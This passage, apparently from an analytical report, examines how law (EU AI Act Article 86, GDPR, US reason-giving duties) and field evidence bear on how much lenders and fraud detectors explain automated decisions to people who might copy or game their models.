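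Attackers are harder to study this way because they have no reason to answer a survey honestly. A payment company eventually learns which transactions were fraudulent, so it can estimate how common fraud is. But a lender may never find out that a competitor has copied its model. The attack experiments described earlier measure queries saved and accuracy gained, which are only part of what the lender needs to know.

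### What the law lets the operator choose

The law rules out some of the strategies that the models allow. The two legal minimums from the first section, the US duty to give principal reasons and the EU ruling on automated credit checks under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), still apply in December 2026.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right can apply even when a human made the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but excludes detecting financial fraud, so an operator like the payment company that used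 GAMER would have more freedom than a lender.

It isn't entirely clear whether people can use this right yet. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It kept the general date, except for provisions with dates of their own (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), but postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as employment and access to essential services until 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

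According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed requirements are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But Section 1 of Chapter III contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, so an operator could argue that until this test applies, no system is legally high-risk and Article 86 covers nothing.

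These minimums are close to the principal reasons in the invented example, so they wouldn't change the lender's best choice there. If a stricter law required the lender to provide at least full attributions, and a copy was worth 7 to an attacker, the lender would do better to publish the whole model, since attackers would copy it either way.

The law also makes some strategies in the other models unrealistic. In Kumari and colleagues' model, the operator can permanently block a suspicious user and stop giving them explanations. A US lender can close a suspicious online account, but it must still give reasons if it refuses a genuine application from the person using it.

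Requiring more explanation can also hurt the people it is supposed to help. *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, published in *Marketing Science*, models two competing firms whose customers have different preferences. The firms choose how deeply to explain their AI's decisions and by what method, while a policymaker tries to maximise the benefit to consumers. Without regulation, the firms can offer partial explanations in equilibrium. In some cases, requiring full explanations leaves both firms and consumers worse off, and a flexible policy does better than either full transparency or no regulation. The model has no attacker, so it doesn't support withholding explanations for security reasons.

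### Evidence from systems in use

No study in the first table reports that an operator varied how much a deployed system explained and measured how attackers responded. GAMER's deployment comes closest to a field test of a game against attackers, but the company changed its fraud detector, not its explanations. The airport and patrol systems are older examples of security games in use, but they don't explain decisions.

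There is some evidence that attackers can work out a real lender's rule without being told it. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months studying how a lender approved loans. The fraudster used 30 SIM cards to generate data, deciphered the lender's algorithms and took $30,000 in one day. A defence that judged each account separately, like the one Kumari and colleagues model, could have missed this attack.

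Expensive gaming also followed the disclosure of a rule in a Colombian welfare programme. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites a 2011 study of the programme by Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover. After local officials learned the eligibility formula, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of people hiding their assets and borrowing and lending children. The officials knew the whole formula, so the case doesn't show whether a partial explanation would have led to less manipulation.
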